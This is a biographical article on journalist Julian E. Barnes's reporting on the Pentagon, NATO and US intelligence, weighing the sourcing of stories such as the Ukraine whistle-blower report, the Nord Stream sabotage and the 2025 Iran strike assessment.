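# Julian E. Barnes: His Career as a Pentagon, NATO and Intelligence Reporter

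## Reporting on the military and NATO, 1993 to 2018

Julian E. Barnes is an American journalist who covers the US intelligence agencies for The New York Times, where he has worked in the Washington bureau since 2018. For most of the seventeen years before that, he reported on the American armed forces, and towards the end on NATO. He worked first for the magazine U.S. News & World Report, then for the Los Angeles Times and The Wall Street Journal.

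A beat is the subject or institution that a reporter covers continuously. Barnes's two main beats, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, overlap in subject, but reporters gather information about them in quite different ways.

The Pentagon holds press briefings and has public affairs officers for every branch of the military. For decades, reporters could work inside the building with a pass called the Pentagon Facility Alternate Credential, or PFAC. Applicants supplied a letter from a news organisation confirming their job and assignment, and went through a standard background check. From the early 2000s, they also signed a one-page form with rules such as wearing the badge above the waist. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recorded this history as undisputed in *The New York Times Company v. Department of Defense* (2026), a lawsuit that Barnes and the Times brought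 over the pass. Both sides also accepted that Barnes had attended hundreds of Pentagon briefings since 2004, and that being there regularly let him attend briefings called at short notice and ask spokespeople follow-up questions afterwards.

Much of the pass's value came from access outside the briefing room. Reporters had desks in the building from the 1970s and could walk the corridors between the press offices without an escort, though secure areas stayed closed to them. Barnes wrote in a declaration that parts of the Pentagon resemble a shopping mall, with a food court, a bank and a dry cleaner. The court quoted him in a second opinion titled *The New York Times Company v. Department of Defense* (2026). It also quoted the Times columnist Maureen Dowd, who described how reporters could wait for Jim Mattis, a defence secretary in Donald Trump's first term, to collect his shirts, and then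 talk to him off the record on the walk back to his office.

Little of this exists at the CIA and its sister agencies, where most of the work is classified and there is no resident press corps. Reporters there depend far more on anonymous sources, people whose identity the reporter knows but agrees not to publish. Readers cannot judge these sources themselves, so they have to consider how many there were, what put them in a position to know, and whether a rival newspaper or a later document supports the story. Pentagon reporters also rely on anonymous sources, though to a lesser degree. The New York Times' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) cites the paper's December 2025 report about a military strike on a boat in the Caribbean, which was based on five US officials who spoke separately and anonymously.

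### Little Rock, New York and Karbala

The fullest outline of Barnes's early career is in a memo by Elisabeth Bumiller, then the Times's Washington bureau chief, announcing his hiring to her staff, which Roush (2018) published in *WSJ reporter Barnes joining New York Times*. Barnes comes from Maine and graduated from Harvard in 1993. He worked on The Harvard Crimson, the student daily, and later told an interviewer, in Zócalo Public Square's *I Have an Extraordinarily Messy Desk*, that he had spent far too much time in its offices. His first job was at the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette in Little Rock, where he covered the police at night and then, or perhaps at the same time, education. Bumiller gave no dates for the job.

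Barnes first worked at The New York Times from 1998 to 2001, as what the paper calls an intermediate reporter. He wrote for the business section and a weekly section about the city, and helped out for a time in the press room at City Hall. The New York Times' staff page *Julian E. Barnes*, as it appeared online in March 2023, lists only the Journal, the Los Angeles Times and U.S. News as his earlier employers. The page probably omits his first tour at the Times because its subject is his experience in national security, and he had none in those years.

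That changed with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Barnes told Zócalo that he was covering toys and soap that day, and that afterwards the subject "felt a little off point". He did not name his employer in the interview, but that beat would fit the Times's business section. In 2018, Bumiller credited him with seventeen years in national security journalism, which would also put his start in 2001.

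Barnes had joined U.S. News & World Report by the eve of the Iraq war. The Pentagon was then embedding journalists with military units, which meant they lived and traveled with the troops. Barnes was in line to join a coalition water purification team, but Mark Mazzetti, a colleague at the magazine, got him a place with the Army's 101st Airborne Division instead, which took him into the fighting.

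He described those weeks soon after his return in CNN's *Interview With Julian Barnes* (2003), broadcast on 20 April. The anchor introduced him as a senior editor at the magazine. He told her he had not expected soldiers to be so open. He said officers let him watch them plan, and that he walked into cities with the infantry and ran into buildings beside them.

In Karbala, a city south-west of Baghdad, Barnes followed a company of the division's 2nd Brigade. On the first day of fighting there, the soldiers ran out of water and came under small-arms fire, and a rocket-propelled grenade destroyed one of their armoured vehicles. A sergeant who had fought his way to the top of a building shot a man carrying a grenade launcher. A child then ran out towards the weapon. The sergeant screamed at the child to get away and fired a warning shot. When the child picked up the launcher, he shot the child.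 The sergeant told Barnes about it the next day. His officers had assured him that he had done the right thing, and he believed so too, but he was struggling with it and called it the most terrible thing he had ever done.

Few reporters outside the unit could have got that story within a day. It is also one man's account of a killing, and Barnes mentioned no Iraqi witness to it on CNN. He said the embed system had worked because it brought reporters close enough to soldiers to tell their stories honestly. He added that no news organisation could cover a war with embeds alone, and that it also needed "unilaterals", reporters who moved independently of any unit.

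Other journalists who covered the invasion described the limits of embedding more sharply than Barnes did on CNN, though he shared their main point that it gave reporters a narrow view. One who also travelled with the 101st wrote in the University of Michigan's *Reports From Our Fellows Archives* that anyone who left the division to pursue another story would not have been allowed back. That left mainly the skill and character of American troops to report on. A unilateral reporter, writing in the same collection, thought the programme was good for journalism overall because hundreds of reporters now understood the military better, but also judged it "largely a propaganda coup" for the Pentagon.

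### The Los Angeles Times

The Defense Department first issued Barnes a PFAC in 2004, according to the complaint that The New York Times filed in 2025. He later became a Pentagon reporter in the Washington bureau of the Los Angeles Times. Bumiller gives no dates for this post in her memo either, but she mentions his coverage of the troop surges in Iraq, the reinforcements that the United States sent from 2007 to reduce the violence there. She also mentions a week he spent with Michael Flynn at the Kabul headquarters of the International Security Assistance Force, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. Flynn was then a major general in charge of intelligence for the war, and in 2017 he served briefly as President Trump's national security adviser.

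One profile, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. intelligence chief in Afghanistan wages battle for resources* from November 2009, fits that week in subject, place and newspaper, although the match is circumstantial. It opens at the Kabul headquarters. A syndicated version, Gulf News' *The 'chief operating officer' in Afghanistan*, continues with Flynn in a fortified teleconference room, pressing for more Predator drones, satellites and intelligence analysts while a senior officer in the United States seems reluctant to reassign them. Photographs that the Los Angeles Times (2009) ran with the story show him on his way to the morning briefing, where representatives of the allied forces met every day. The profile was reported from inside the headquarters with the general's cooperation and, somewhat like embedded reporting, gives a close view of his argument for resources from his side.

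Barnes and Laura King wrote a second article about Flynn, *Intelligence overhaul ordered for Afghanistan*, in the Los Angeles Times of 5 January 2010. Small Wars Journal, a website on irregular warfare, credited it to both of them. Flynn and two co-authors had just published a critique of their own intelligence service through the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Barnes and King reported his complaint that analysts had so little data they could hardly assess even the most important Afghan districts. Flynn still wanted intelligence to help kill or capture enemy leaders, but he thought the military had put too much effort into this and too little into understanding local conditions, such as the strengths of local officials. He wanted reports on those conditions to go to allied armies and aid organisations as well.

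The main evidence here was a public document with a named general on its cover, so readers could check the reporters' summary against the original. Because the document was public, the story was not an exclusive. Small Wars Journal also listed articles on the critique from The Washington Post, The Wall Street Journal and U.S. News. It listed one from Reuters on the Pentagon's displeasure, in which officials called Flynn's way of publishing the critique "irregular".

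### The Wall Street Journal in Washington

Barnes moved to The Wall Street Journal later in 2010. This date is inferred from his Los Angeles Times byline that January and Bumiller's statement in June 2018 that he had spent the last eight years at the Journal. He began there as a Pentagon reporter. His best-documented work from the period is a front-page article of 4 November 2011 on the CIA's covert drone campaign in Pakistan, written with his colleagues Adam Entous and Siobhan Gorman.

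The CIA was carrying out both "personality strikes", aimed at a particular person, usually a senior figure in Al Qaeda or an allied group, and "signature strikes", aimed at groups of men it had identified as fighters without necessarily knowing who they were. Signature strikes killed more people, most of them of low rank, and the argument inside the Obama administration was largely about them. *Inside Executive Branch Policy Discussions on Drone Strikes* (2011), a commentary published the same day on the international law blog Opinio Juris, discussed the article in detail. The State Department, particularly Cameron Munter, the ambassador in Islamabad, wanted more weight given to Pakistan's anger at not being told or asked in advance. But advance warnings to Pakistan had sometimes leaked to the targets. The Defense Department feared for its supply routes to Afghanistan. Others worried about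 the stability of the Pakistani government, or asked whether the programme could shrink now that Osama bin Laden was dead.

Entous, Gorman and Barnes reported the terms of the settlement. If the ambassador objected to a strike, the CIA director or his deputy would first try to resolve the matter with the ambassador. If that failed, the secretary of state could appeal directly to the CIA director. If those two could not agree, the director decided. One senior official told the reporters, "There are just more people in the car." The State Department's objections would now be heard, but it could not veto a strike.

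The commentator at Opinio Juris understood that the article had taken months and noted that it did not centre on a leaked memo. The reporters had pieced it together from many people, some of whom disagreed about what had happened. One unnamed participant in the discussions recalled Tom Donilon, the national security adviser, pressing the CIA on whether it was concentrating on the right targets, and remarked that killing foot soldiers every day would not change the course of the war. An unnamed senior official would not discuss the closed meetings but denied that Donilon was second-guessing the agency's methods. The reporters printed both accounts, so it is fairly clear that the question came up but less clear how hard Donilon pushed.

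Four days later, Barnes's former newspaper, the Los Angeles Times, published *U.S. put new restrictions on CIA drone strikes in Pakistan* (2011), which also reported the tighter rules and dated some of them to June. It cited a tally by the website Long War Journal that bears on the dispute over foot soldiers. By that count, strikes since June had killed 235 suspected militants, of whom 13, or 5.5 per cent, were significant Al Qaeda figures or militant commanders. The article is useful but not conclusive confirmation of the new rules, because its officials were also anonymous and nobody outside the two newsrooms can tell whether both papers spoke to the same ones.

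Opinio Juris also credited the Journal's team with first revealing the distinction between the two kinds of strike "a couple of years ago". Barnes had been at the newspaper for less than two years when Opinio Juris wrote this, so his part in that earlier work is uncertain.

There is little evidence about the rest of the partnership. In a memo welcoming a new colleague, Bumiller credited Barnes, Entous and Gorman with exclusives on secret hostage rescue missions in Syria and on troop deployments to Afghanistan, Iraq and elsewhere, without giving headlines or dates. People are generous in such memos, but she was also writing as a competitor, and she admitted that these stories had made some in her own bureau scramble to catch up. Newspapers don't like to admit this about a rival, so it is reasonable to accept that the Journal had the stories first. The memo doesn't show how well their details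 held up.

### Brussels

At some point the Journal moved Barnes to Brussels, where NATO has its headquarters, and he wrote there about the alliance, terrorism and the American military in Europe. Neither Bumiller nor the Times's lawyers dated the move. A byline places him in Brussels on 4 October 2017, but he may have arrived a year or more earlier. The New York Times' complaint states that he held a PFAC, the Pentagon press pass, continuously from 2004 to August 2025 except for about 18 months in 2016 and 2017. That gap does not reliably date the move, because he had the pass back by the end of 2017 at the latest, and Brussels was still his most recent post when the Times hired him in mid-2018. He kept up his ties to Washington in other ways too, and told Zócalo that his desk in Brussels had a telephone line with a Washington number.

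*Russia Targets NATO Soldier Smartphones, Western Officials Say* (Grove, Barnes and Hinshaw, 2017) reported that, according to Western military officials, Russia was breaking into NATO soldiers' personal phones to gain operational information, gauge troop strength and intimidate the soldiers. NATO had sent 4,000 troops to Poland and the Baltic states that year to protect its border with Russia. Thomas Grove reported from Estonia and Drew Hinshaw from Poland, both from towns where the troops were stationed, while Barnes worked from Brussels, where NATO has its headquarters.

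The three reporters drew on soldiers' and officers' accounts of what had happened to them. *NATO soldiers say phones hacked by Russia* (Schultz, 2017), a follow-up for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, summarised some of these accounts. Strangers had approached soldiers in public and recited personal details about them, and an American lieutenant colonel feared that the Russians were tracking him through his phone. The evidence that the Russian state was responsible was the judgement of US and other Western officials, who said they had no doubt. They inferred this, plausibly, because the campaign seemed to be coordinated at state level and used equipment beyond the reach of most civilians, including drones fitted with surveillance electronics. Russian officials denied that Moscow stages such attacks, and the Russian Defence Ministry did not answer the reporters' request for comment.

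Reporting in the following days supported the soldiers' accounts. Lieutenant Colonel Christopher L'Heureux, an American officer who commanded the NATO base in Poland, gave his account on the record to the US public broadcaster PBS. Fannin (2017), in *How this NATO commander discovered someone in Moscow tried to hack his phone*, dated the interview to the Monday, two days before the Journal published its article. Given his rank and posting, L'Heureux may well be the lieutenant colonel in that article, in which case PBS confirmed one of the Journal's cases rather than adding another.

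Officials were more guarded. The US ambassador to NATO, Kay Bailey Hutchison, promised to raise the matter. A NATO military official told Schultz that the alliance had seen "attempts to undermine troops" in the region, without naming Russia or mentioning the phones. Outside experts accepted the reports but disagreed about how much they mattered. Bruno Lete, a defence analyst at the German Marshall Fund in Brussels, thought the military problem was easy to solve, since commanders could order troops to leave their phones behind. He considered the effect on morale a greater burden. Joe Shenouda, a former Dutch intelligence officer, worried more about the in-person approaches, because an agent who already knew about a soldier's private life might get the soldier to reveal more. Toomas Ilves, a former president of Estonia, pointed out that all of this had been happening in Ukraine since 2014.

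Barnes also wrote about military technology in his last months at the Journal. *The New Arms Race in AI* (Barnes and Chin, 2018), written with the Journal reporter Josh Chin and published on 2 March, described a contest between China and the United States over artificial intelligence. The article begins in about 2014, with Pentagon planners reviewing estimates of China's military investment. One unnamed planner remembered a "palpable sense of alarm". The planners concluded that Chinese advances would erode America's ability to project power far from its shores, and they began to look for technologies that could restore the advantage. Barnes and Chin reported that by 2018 China was investing heavily in artificial intelligence to gain a military edge, while the Pentagon was determined to keep its own.

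The alarm in that opening and the judgement that China was eroding American power are the planners' own. They had an interest in new weapons programmes and were looking back on a decision they had helped to make, but readers have only the word "planner" by which to judge them. Like the drone article, this account of military planning relied on an unnamed insider.

Barnes left the Journal that summer to cover intelligence for the Times's Washington bureau. Bumiller announced on 28 June that he would start on 9 July, but seven years later the newspaper's lawyers said he had arrived in June.

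## Covering the intelligence agencies for The New York Times, 2018 to 2024

At The New York Times, Barnes again worked under Dean Baquet, the executive editor. Baquet had edited the Los Angeles Times when Barnes was a reporter there, according to the hiring memo that Roush published. In 2019 Baquet had to defend one of Barnes's stories publicly.

The new beat centred on the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the work of all the intelligence agencies. Barnes also covered elections, reporting from Aspen, Colorado, on a new senior post to oversee intelligence on foreign attacks on American elections. He still wrote about the military at times, including a March 2019 obituary of Andrew Marshall, a Pentagon strategist who had shaped American thinking about the Soviet Union and China for more than four decades.

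The Japan Times, which reprints articles from The New York Times, listed twenty under Barnes's name between August 2023 and June 2024. Eight were about Russia or its war in Ukraine and five were about the Middle East. The rest covered Chinese espionage, Donald Trump's relations with the intelligence agencies, the killing of a Sikh leader in Canada and, in two articles, unidentified flying objects. An editor in Tokyo chose these for Japanese readers, so the proportions are only a rough guide to what Barnes wrote.

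Barnes shared the byline on most of his contested stories, usually with reporters who covered a neighbouring part of the government. His most frequent co-author on them was Adam Goldman, who covered the FBI and worked with him on the whistle-blower story of 2019, a report on lost CIA informants in 2021 and the Nord Stream story of 2023. Michael Schmidt, who covered national security and federal investigations, and Katie Benner, who covered the Justice Department, joined them in 2019. Adam Entous, his old partner at The Wall Street Journal, was a co-author again in 2023. David Sanger, who covers the Trump administration and national security, shared a byline with him in February 2025 on *C.I.A. Sends White House Unclassified Email Listing Employee Names* (Sanger and Barnes, 2025). By then, according to the article's credit lines, Barnes's own beat had widened to include "international security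 matters".

### The Ukraine whistle-blower

In August 2019 a CIA officer filed a complaint with Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, alleging that President Trump was trying to get Ukraine's help in the 2020 election. The complaint centred on a 25 July phone call in which Trump asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to investigate Joe Biden and his son. By the time Congress made the complaint public on 26 September, it had already led House Democrats to open an impeachment inquiry, but the public knew nothing about the person who had filed it.

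That afternoon Goldman, Schmidt and Barnes (2019), in *Whistle-Blower Is a C.I.A. Officer*, reported that the whistle-blower was a male CIA officer who had been assigned to the White House for a time and had since returned to the agency. They attributed this to three people who knew his identity. They added, based on the complaint, that he seemed to be an analyst by training and knew Ukrainian politics well. They wrote that this expertise would probably make lawmakers more confident in the complaint, which Trump was dismissing as second-hand because the officer had not heard the call himself.

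The Associated Press confirmed the report, according to Axios' *N.Y. Times defends decision to publish whistleblower ID details* (2019), so its accuracy was hardly in doubt, and the argument was about whether to print it. Andrew Bakaj, the officer's lead lawyer, would not confirm that his client worked for the CIA, and told the reporters that publishing any identifying detail was "deeply concerning and reckless" because it could put the officer in harm's way. The reporters quoted Bakaj high up in the article. Task & Purpose's *Critics blast New York Times for outing whistleblower as CIA officer* (2019) warned that the details would probably make the man easier to identify, both for the White House and for anyone else looking. Nada Bakos, a former CIA analyst, told the same website that the Times had endangered this whistle-blower and future ones. CJR's *Was the Times right to 'out' the Ukraine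 whistleblower?* (2019) recorded that NBC News refused to repeat the details.

Another former CIA analyst, Peritz (2019), made the most detailed case against the newspaper in *A Wildly Irresponsible Cover-Blowing Article on a Whistleblower*. He thought that hundreds of people, including White House staff, colleagues and neighbours, now had enough information to work out the whistleblower's name, and that amateur sleuths online would soon follow. He also thought the Times was inconsistent, because it routinely protected Trump aides who spoke to it anonymously and had published an opinion article by a senior official without naming him. The whistleblower had instead gone through the proper channels, and Peritz suspected that he would have been safer leaking to the Times.

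Baquet first said, in the original article, that the officer's credibility and place in the government were essential to understanding whether the president had abused his power. Trump had called the complaint a "political hack job", and as the criticism grew, Baquet said readers should be able to judge that for themselves, knowing that its author worked for a nonpolitical agency and understood the White House from the inside. He then added that, as the newspaper understood it, the White House had already known the man was a CIA officer.

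The evidence for that last point appeared the same evening, when Barnes, Schmidt, Goldman and Benner rewrote the article around new reporting. The New York Times' *White House Knew of Whistle-Blower's Allegations* (2019) reported that the officer had first taken his concerns, anonymously, to the CIA's general counsel, Courtney Simmons Elwood. The rules required her to find out whether the concerns had a reasonable basis. She called John Eisenberg, a White House lawyer, and on 14 August they spoke to the head of the Justice Department's national security division. The officer, meanwhile, had learned that she was in touch with the White House, and he concluded that the CIA was not taking him seriously. This was partly why he filed the formal complaint, which carried legal protection. Dan Meyer, who had once run the agencies' whistle-blowing programme, told the reporters that people who go to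 general counsels are "like tuna in a shark tank".

The reporters were still correcting this chronology as they published it, and editors at The New York Times changed the article eight times. In one version the officer filed his formal complaint about two weeks after his anonymous warning, and in another he filed it within a week.

Jon Allsop, in his CJR commentary, thought the new reporting made the decision to publish look better, since the Times had apparently not exposed the officer to his superiors. But he found the timing unclear, because one published version of Baquet's statement lacked the line about the White House. The editors may have had that reason in mind when they first published, or they may have found it afterwards.

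Even if they did have it, it covers only part of what they printed. By the newspaper's own account, Elwood did not know the officer's name, so she could not have passed it on. The White House knew that somebody at the CIA was worried. The Times told its readers that he was a man who had worked at the White House and returned to the agency. The people Peritz feared were mostly strangers who had known none of this. Peritz admitted, though, that he had already guessed from the complaint's prose style that a CIA analyst wrote it, so some of the exposure came from the complaint itself. Baquet's argument from credibility is stronger than his argument from what the White House knew. But by then readers had other ways to judge the complaint, including the White House's own reconstruction of the call and the inspector general's finding that the complaint was credible.

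On 26 November, in a radio interview carried by Alabama Public Radio (2019), Barnes discussed a further report that Trump already knew of the complaint when he released military aid to Ukraine. Democrats found the timing suspicious. Barnes said the reporters knew that the president's lawyers had briefed him on the outlines of the complaint, but not exactly what they had told him. He also pointed out that the complaint mentioned the aid but did not emphasize it.

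The complaint became a political issue again in Trump's second term. In April 2026 the Republican-led House Intelligence Committee published two declassified transcripts of Atkinson's 2019 testimony, which it announced in *Chairman Crawford Releases Transcripts from 2019 Hearings with Former ICIG Michael Atkinson* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Whistleblower contacted Democrats before filing Trump complaint that led to first impeachment* (2026) reported that the transcripts showed the officer had been in contact with congressional Democrats before filing the complaint and had not disclosed this on the form. The Times had already reported, in an article that Political Wire summarised, that Adam Schiff, the Democrat who then chaired the committee, heard the outlines of the officer's concerns days before the officer filed it.

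Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, referred the matter to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, told Cohen, Perez and Lyngaas, in *DNI Tulsi Gabbard sends criminal referral over Trump's 2019 impeachment*, that there had been no misconduct and the referral would only frighten off future whistle-blowers. The transcripts do not undermine Barnes and his colleagues' reporting on the officer's employment, but they bear on Baquet's defence because a reader weighing the officer's credibility would have wanted to know about the Democrats as well as the CIA.

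### The lost informants

On 5 October 2021, Barnes and Goldman (2021) reported in the Times story *Captured, Killed, Compromised* that CIA counterintelligence officials had sent a top-secret cable to every agency station and base in the world the week before. The officials had reviewed dozens of cases from recent years in which rival services had killed, arrested or probably compromised foreigners who spied for the United States.

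The cable put much of the blame on CIA officers, who had trusted sources too easily, underestimated foreign services and recruited too fast. It called this placing "mission over security". As a possible explanation, Barnes and Goldman cited former officials who said the agency promotes its front-line spies for recruiting informants, and seldom for discovering that an informant is secretly working for the other side. Meanwhile, Russia, China, Iran and Pakistan had become better at tracking CIA officers to their sources, using tools such as facial recognition and artificial intelligence.

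The reporters relied on unnamed people who had read the cable or knew of it. Douglas London, the one former operative who spoke on the record, said he had not known the cable existed. He could support the general complaint that nobody at the agency is held accountable for a lost informant, but he could not confirm the cable itself. The complaint was also close to the argument of a book he had just published. The version printed by Barnes's first employer, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, as *CIA issues warning on informants*, says the cable gave the exact number of informants whom rival services had executed, but does not include the number. Readers learned that the losses worried the agency a good deal, but not how large they were. The people who wrote the cable did not fully know how many informants had become double agents, either.

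Researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital surveillance, later found independent evidence for one cause of such losses. They examined a website with a hidden messaging tool that a CIA informant in Iran had used to reach his handlers before Iranian authorities captured him. He spent seven years in prison. Working with the Reuters reporter Joel Schectman, the researchers confirmed that the network behind the website was "fatally insecure". This supports the finding that the CIA had been careless with its sources, but it points to the agency's equipment, whereas the cable had stressed the judgement of individual officers.

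### The Nord Stream pipelines

Explosions on 26 September 2022 wrecked three of the four strands of the Nord Stream pipelines, which Russia and its partners had built to carry gas under the Baltic Sea to Germany. For months nobody could say publicly who had done it. Poland and Ukraine accused Russia, and Russia accused Britain. In February 2023 the investigative reporter Seymour Hersh wrote that the United States had carried out the attack on President Biden's orders, but American officials denied it.

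In *Intelligence Suggests Pro-Ukrainian Group Sabotaged Pipelines, U.S. Officials Say*, published on 7 March 2023, Entous, Barnes and Goldman reported that new intelligence suggested a pro-Ukrainian group was responsible for the sabotage. They described this as the first significant known lead. Officials who had reviewed the intelligence thought the saboteurs were probably opponents of Vladimir Putin who were Ukrainian, Russian or a mixture of both. They had no evidence that Zelensky or his closest aides were involved, or that any Ukrainian official had directed the operation.

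All the American officials who discussed the intelligence were anonymous. They would not describe it, explain how the agencies had obtained it or say how strong it was, and they disagreed about how much weight to give it. They also had a possible motive for playing down Ukraine's role because, as the reporters noted, blaming Kyiv could turn German opinion against the war effort and make Western unity harder to maintain. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, called the reports "a coordinated spread of disinformation" and complained that investigators had shut Russia out. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Zelensky, said that Ukraine had nothing to do with the explosions and that he knew nothing about pro-Ukrainian sabotage groups.

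Entous, Barnes and Goldman acknowledged most of these weaknesses in the article. They wrote that officials had reached no firm conclusions and had left open the possibility that a proxy force with ties to the Ukrainian government or its security services had acted off the books. They added that American agencies had limited insight into Ukrainian decisions. Those agencies already believed that "elements" of the Ukrainian government had authorised the car bomb that killed Daria Dugina, the daughter of a Russian nationalist, five weeks before the pipelines blew up, although Kyiv denied it.

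Some of this caution was missing from a photo caption in the same article. It said officials "did not believe" that Zelensky, his top aides or other parts of his government knew of the sabotage or took part, which is a stronger claim than having no evidence. The next morning Just Security's *Early Edition* (2023), a news digest for national security specialists, described the group as "unaffiliated with the government", a firmer statement than any official had made in the body of the article.

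German investigators have since put together a much fuller account, which the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest criminal court, set out in a December 2025 decision, *StB 60/25*. According to that account, the crew placed the explosives and sailed a yacht back to the island of Rügen, and a driver took one of the suspects home to Ukraine three days before the blasts. The court found it highly probable that a foreign state had ordered the attack, and its wording pointed to Ukraine, according to Militarnyi's *German Court Says Ukraine Linked to Nord Stream Explosions*. The judges were deciding whether to keep the suspect, Serhii Kuznietsov, in custody, and did not rule on his guilt. They also rejected his claim to "combatant privilege", soldiers' protection from prosecution for lawful acts of war, according to DW's *Germany* (2026). Poland has refused to extradite a second suspect.

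Federal prosecutors charged Kuznietsov on 30 June 2026. In their statement, they allege that he and the others acted as Ukrainian servicemen and that he did not act on his own initiative (European Pravda, *Germany*, 2026). They allege that he acted "on the orders of state authorities in Ukraine" (Ford, *Nord Stream blast ordered by Ukraine, say German prosecutors*, 2026). They believe the purpose was to stop the gas permanently and deny Russia income for its war (Marine Technology News, *German Prosecutors Charge Ukrainian in Nord Stream Blasts Case*, 2026). Kuznietsov denies the charges. Ukraine's prosecutor general denied any state involvement and proposed a joint investigation with Germany (Taha, *Ukraine denies involvement in Nord Stream blasts*, 2026).

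Kuznietsov went on trial in Hamburg on 14 October 2026, the first person to be tried over the sabotage. That day his lawyer argued that Russia had used the pipelines as a "weapon" of political and economic pressure, according to AFP's *Trial defence says Russia used Nord Stream pipelines as 'weapon'* (2026). His lawyers also asked the judges to end the case, arguing that he was still a serving soldier and that Ukrainian secrecy law kept him from speaking in his own defence. The judges refused, according to the Associated Press's *German court rejects bid to end Ukrainian ex-officer's trial over Nord Stream* (2026). The court has scheduled hearings until June 2027 but has not set a date for a verdict, according to Boikov and Kostina's *Sledstvie podveli* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Izvestia.

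If the prosecutors are right, the American officials correctly pointed the Times towards Ukraine and away from the Russian government, but described the attackers poorly. The officials said that the divers did not appear to be working for any military or intelligence service, while the prosecutors say the group was made up of servicemen. The proxy force that Entous, Barnes and Goldman mentioned as a possibility is closer, though a team of soldiers under orders is more than a proxy. A European lawmaker briefed by his country's foreign intelligence service told the reporters that the attackers used more than 1,000 pounds of explosives, which also seems too high. The charges describe at least four bombs of 14 to 27 kilograms each, and four of the heaviest would weigh about 240 pounds.

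Even so, the officials' central statement in March 2023, that they had no evidence of direction from Kyiv, may well have been true. The German allegation against "state authorities" does not establish that Zelensky knew, and he has denied that his country was involved. A reader in 2023 could reasonably have concluded from the article that Ukrainians had become the leading suspects, but not that their government had been cleared.

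### Russia's war and sabotage in Europe

Much of Barnes's work in 2024 dealt with the intelligence side of the war in Ukraine. In mid-May he reported that Ukraine was asking the United States for more intelligence on targets inside Russia, while American officials did not want Ukraine to use American weapons or intelligence for attacks across the border. In late June he reported an American estimate that Russia was recruiting 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers a month, roughly as many as it was losing on the battlefield. The dates of both articles are those of their reprints in the Japan Times.

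Another of the reprints, from 27 May, was about Russian sabotage in Europe. Security officials told Barnes that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, was behind a series of arson attacks meant to weaken support for Ukraine. British and other European diplomats were then urging governments to denounce such operations more openly. Officials who shared that aim would have wanted the story published. Their account may still be accurate, but their motive is a reason to look for evidence from the police and the courts as well.

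In April 2024, Barnes reported that some former officials feared Trump would try to weaken the intelligence agencies or undermine their independence if he won a second term that November.

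## Intelligence, war and artificial intelligence: his reporting since 2025

Trump won that election, and in his second term Barnes has again covered the military as well as the intelligence agencies. In its December 2025 complaint over Pentagon press passes, The New York Times described him as a national security reporter who focuses on the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and international security, among other subjects. Lawfare's *Julian Barnes*, his undated contributor page on the national security website, mentions only the intelligence agencies. The newspaper's lawyers had a reason to put the Pentagon first, since they were arguing that he needed access to the building. Still, his best-documented stories from 2025 and 2026, about the bombing of Iran and the Pentagon's quarrel with an AI company, both concerned the Defense Department, so the lawyers' description is probably more accurate.

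Barnes has a new colleague, Dustin Volz, whom the Times hired from The Wall Street Journal to cover cybersecurity and intelligence from April 2026 (Roush, 2026). Volz had earlier covered government hacks and surveillance for Reuters.

### The damage to Iran's nuclear programme

On 21 June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Trump said the strikes had "completely and fully obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Three days later, Barnes published a story with Helene Cooper, Eric Schmitt, Ronen Bergman, Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan. The headline, citing a US report, put the setback to the programme at "Only a Few Months".

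The report in the headline was a preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own intelligence service. A preliminary assessment is an agency's first written judgement after an event, which the agency expects to revise as it gets more evidence. Three days after the strikes, no international inspector had been back inside the sites. The DIA had "low confidence" in its finding, which the Deccan Herald attributed to the early date and the usual difficulty of predicting Iran's nuclear progress. American agencies use this phrase to mean that their evidence is thin or uncertain, not that the finding is probably wrong.

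The headline left out "preliminary", but the article's first sentence, reproduced in a Carnegie Endowment news digest, began "A preliminary classified U.S. report says". CNN and the Associated Press reported the same assessment that day, and the AP's Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) attributed it to two people familiar with it. In *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, written for the Arms Control Association, Davenport (2025) recounted that officials also told CNN that Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium had survived and that its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were largely intact.

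Trump first called the report fake news, but according to the Times, he and his national security team then confirmed that the DIA had written it. The White House called parts of it an "inconclusive, low-confidence intelligence assessment" and said someone had leaked it to undermine the president and the pilots. It also argued that fourteen 30,000-pound bombs, dropped perfectly on their targets, could only have meant "Total Obliteration". Trump called the Times reporters "BAD AND SICK PEOPLE" and accused them of trying to demean the pilots. *Trump attacks news media for reporting on intelligence assessment of Iran strikes* (Bauder, 2025) includes these attacks and a reply from Charles Stadtlander, a Times spokesman, who said that since the administration had now confirmed the report, "their statement was fake, not the Times's reporting."

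The argument about the pilots confused the accuracy of the strike with its effect on Iran's uranium. *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the strike as undoubtedly a great technical achievement. But bombs can hit their targets exactly and still leave uranium intact in a tunnel elsewhere.

Trump's lawyer, Alejandro Brito, wrote to the Times on 25 June and threatened to sue. According to The Independent, he demanded that the newspaper "retract and apologize for" its reporting, which he called "defamatory" and "unpatriotic". He also wrote that the reporting had damaged the president's credibility with the public.

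David McCraw, a lawyer for the Times, refused the next day. His main argument, as quoted by Fox News, was that the intelligence services had issued a preliminary assessment of a delay of only a few months. "That is what we reported", he said. He also cited Trump's own words in response to Brito. Brito's letter claimed that the strikes had "unequivocally eliminated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, but after the article appeared Trump had said "we don't know" how much damage they had done, though it could have been "very severe". TheWrap's *NY Times Defends Iran Reporting, Despite Trump's Threat to Sue* printed both parts of the reply.

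McCraw is right in his main argument that a newspaper that accurately reports an agency's conclusion has not made a mistake if the agency later changes its mind. But Barnes and his colleagues also used the assessment to test the president's claim, which they wrote it suggested was "overstated". For that purpose it matters whether the DIA was right, and other officials began to contradict it almost at once.

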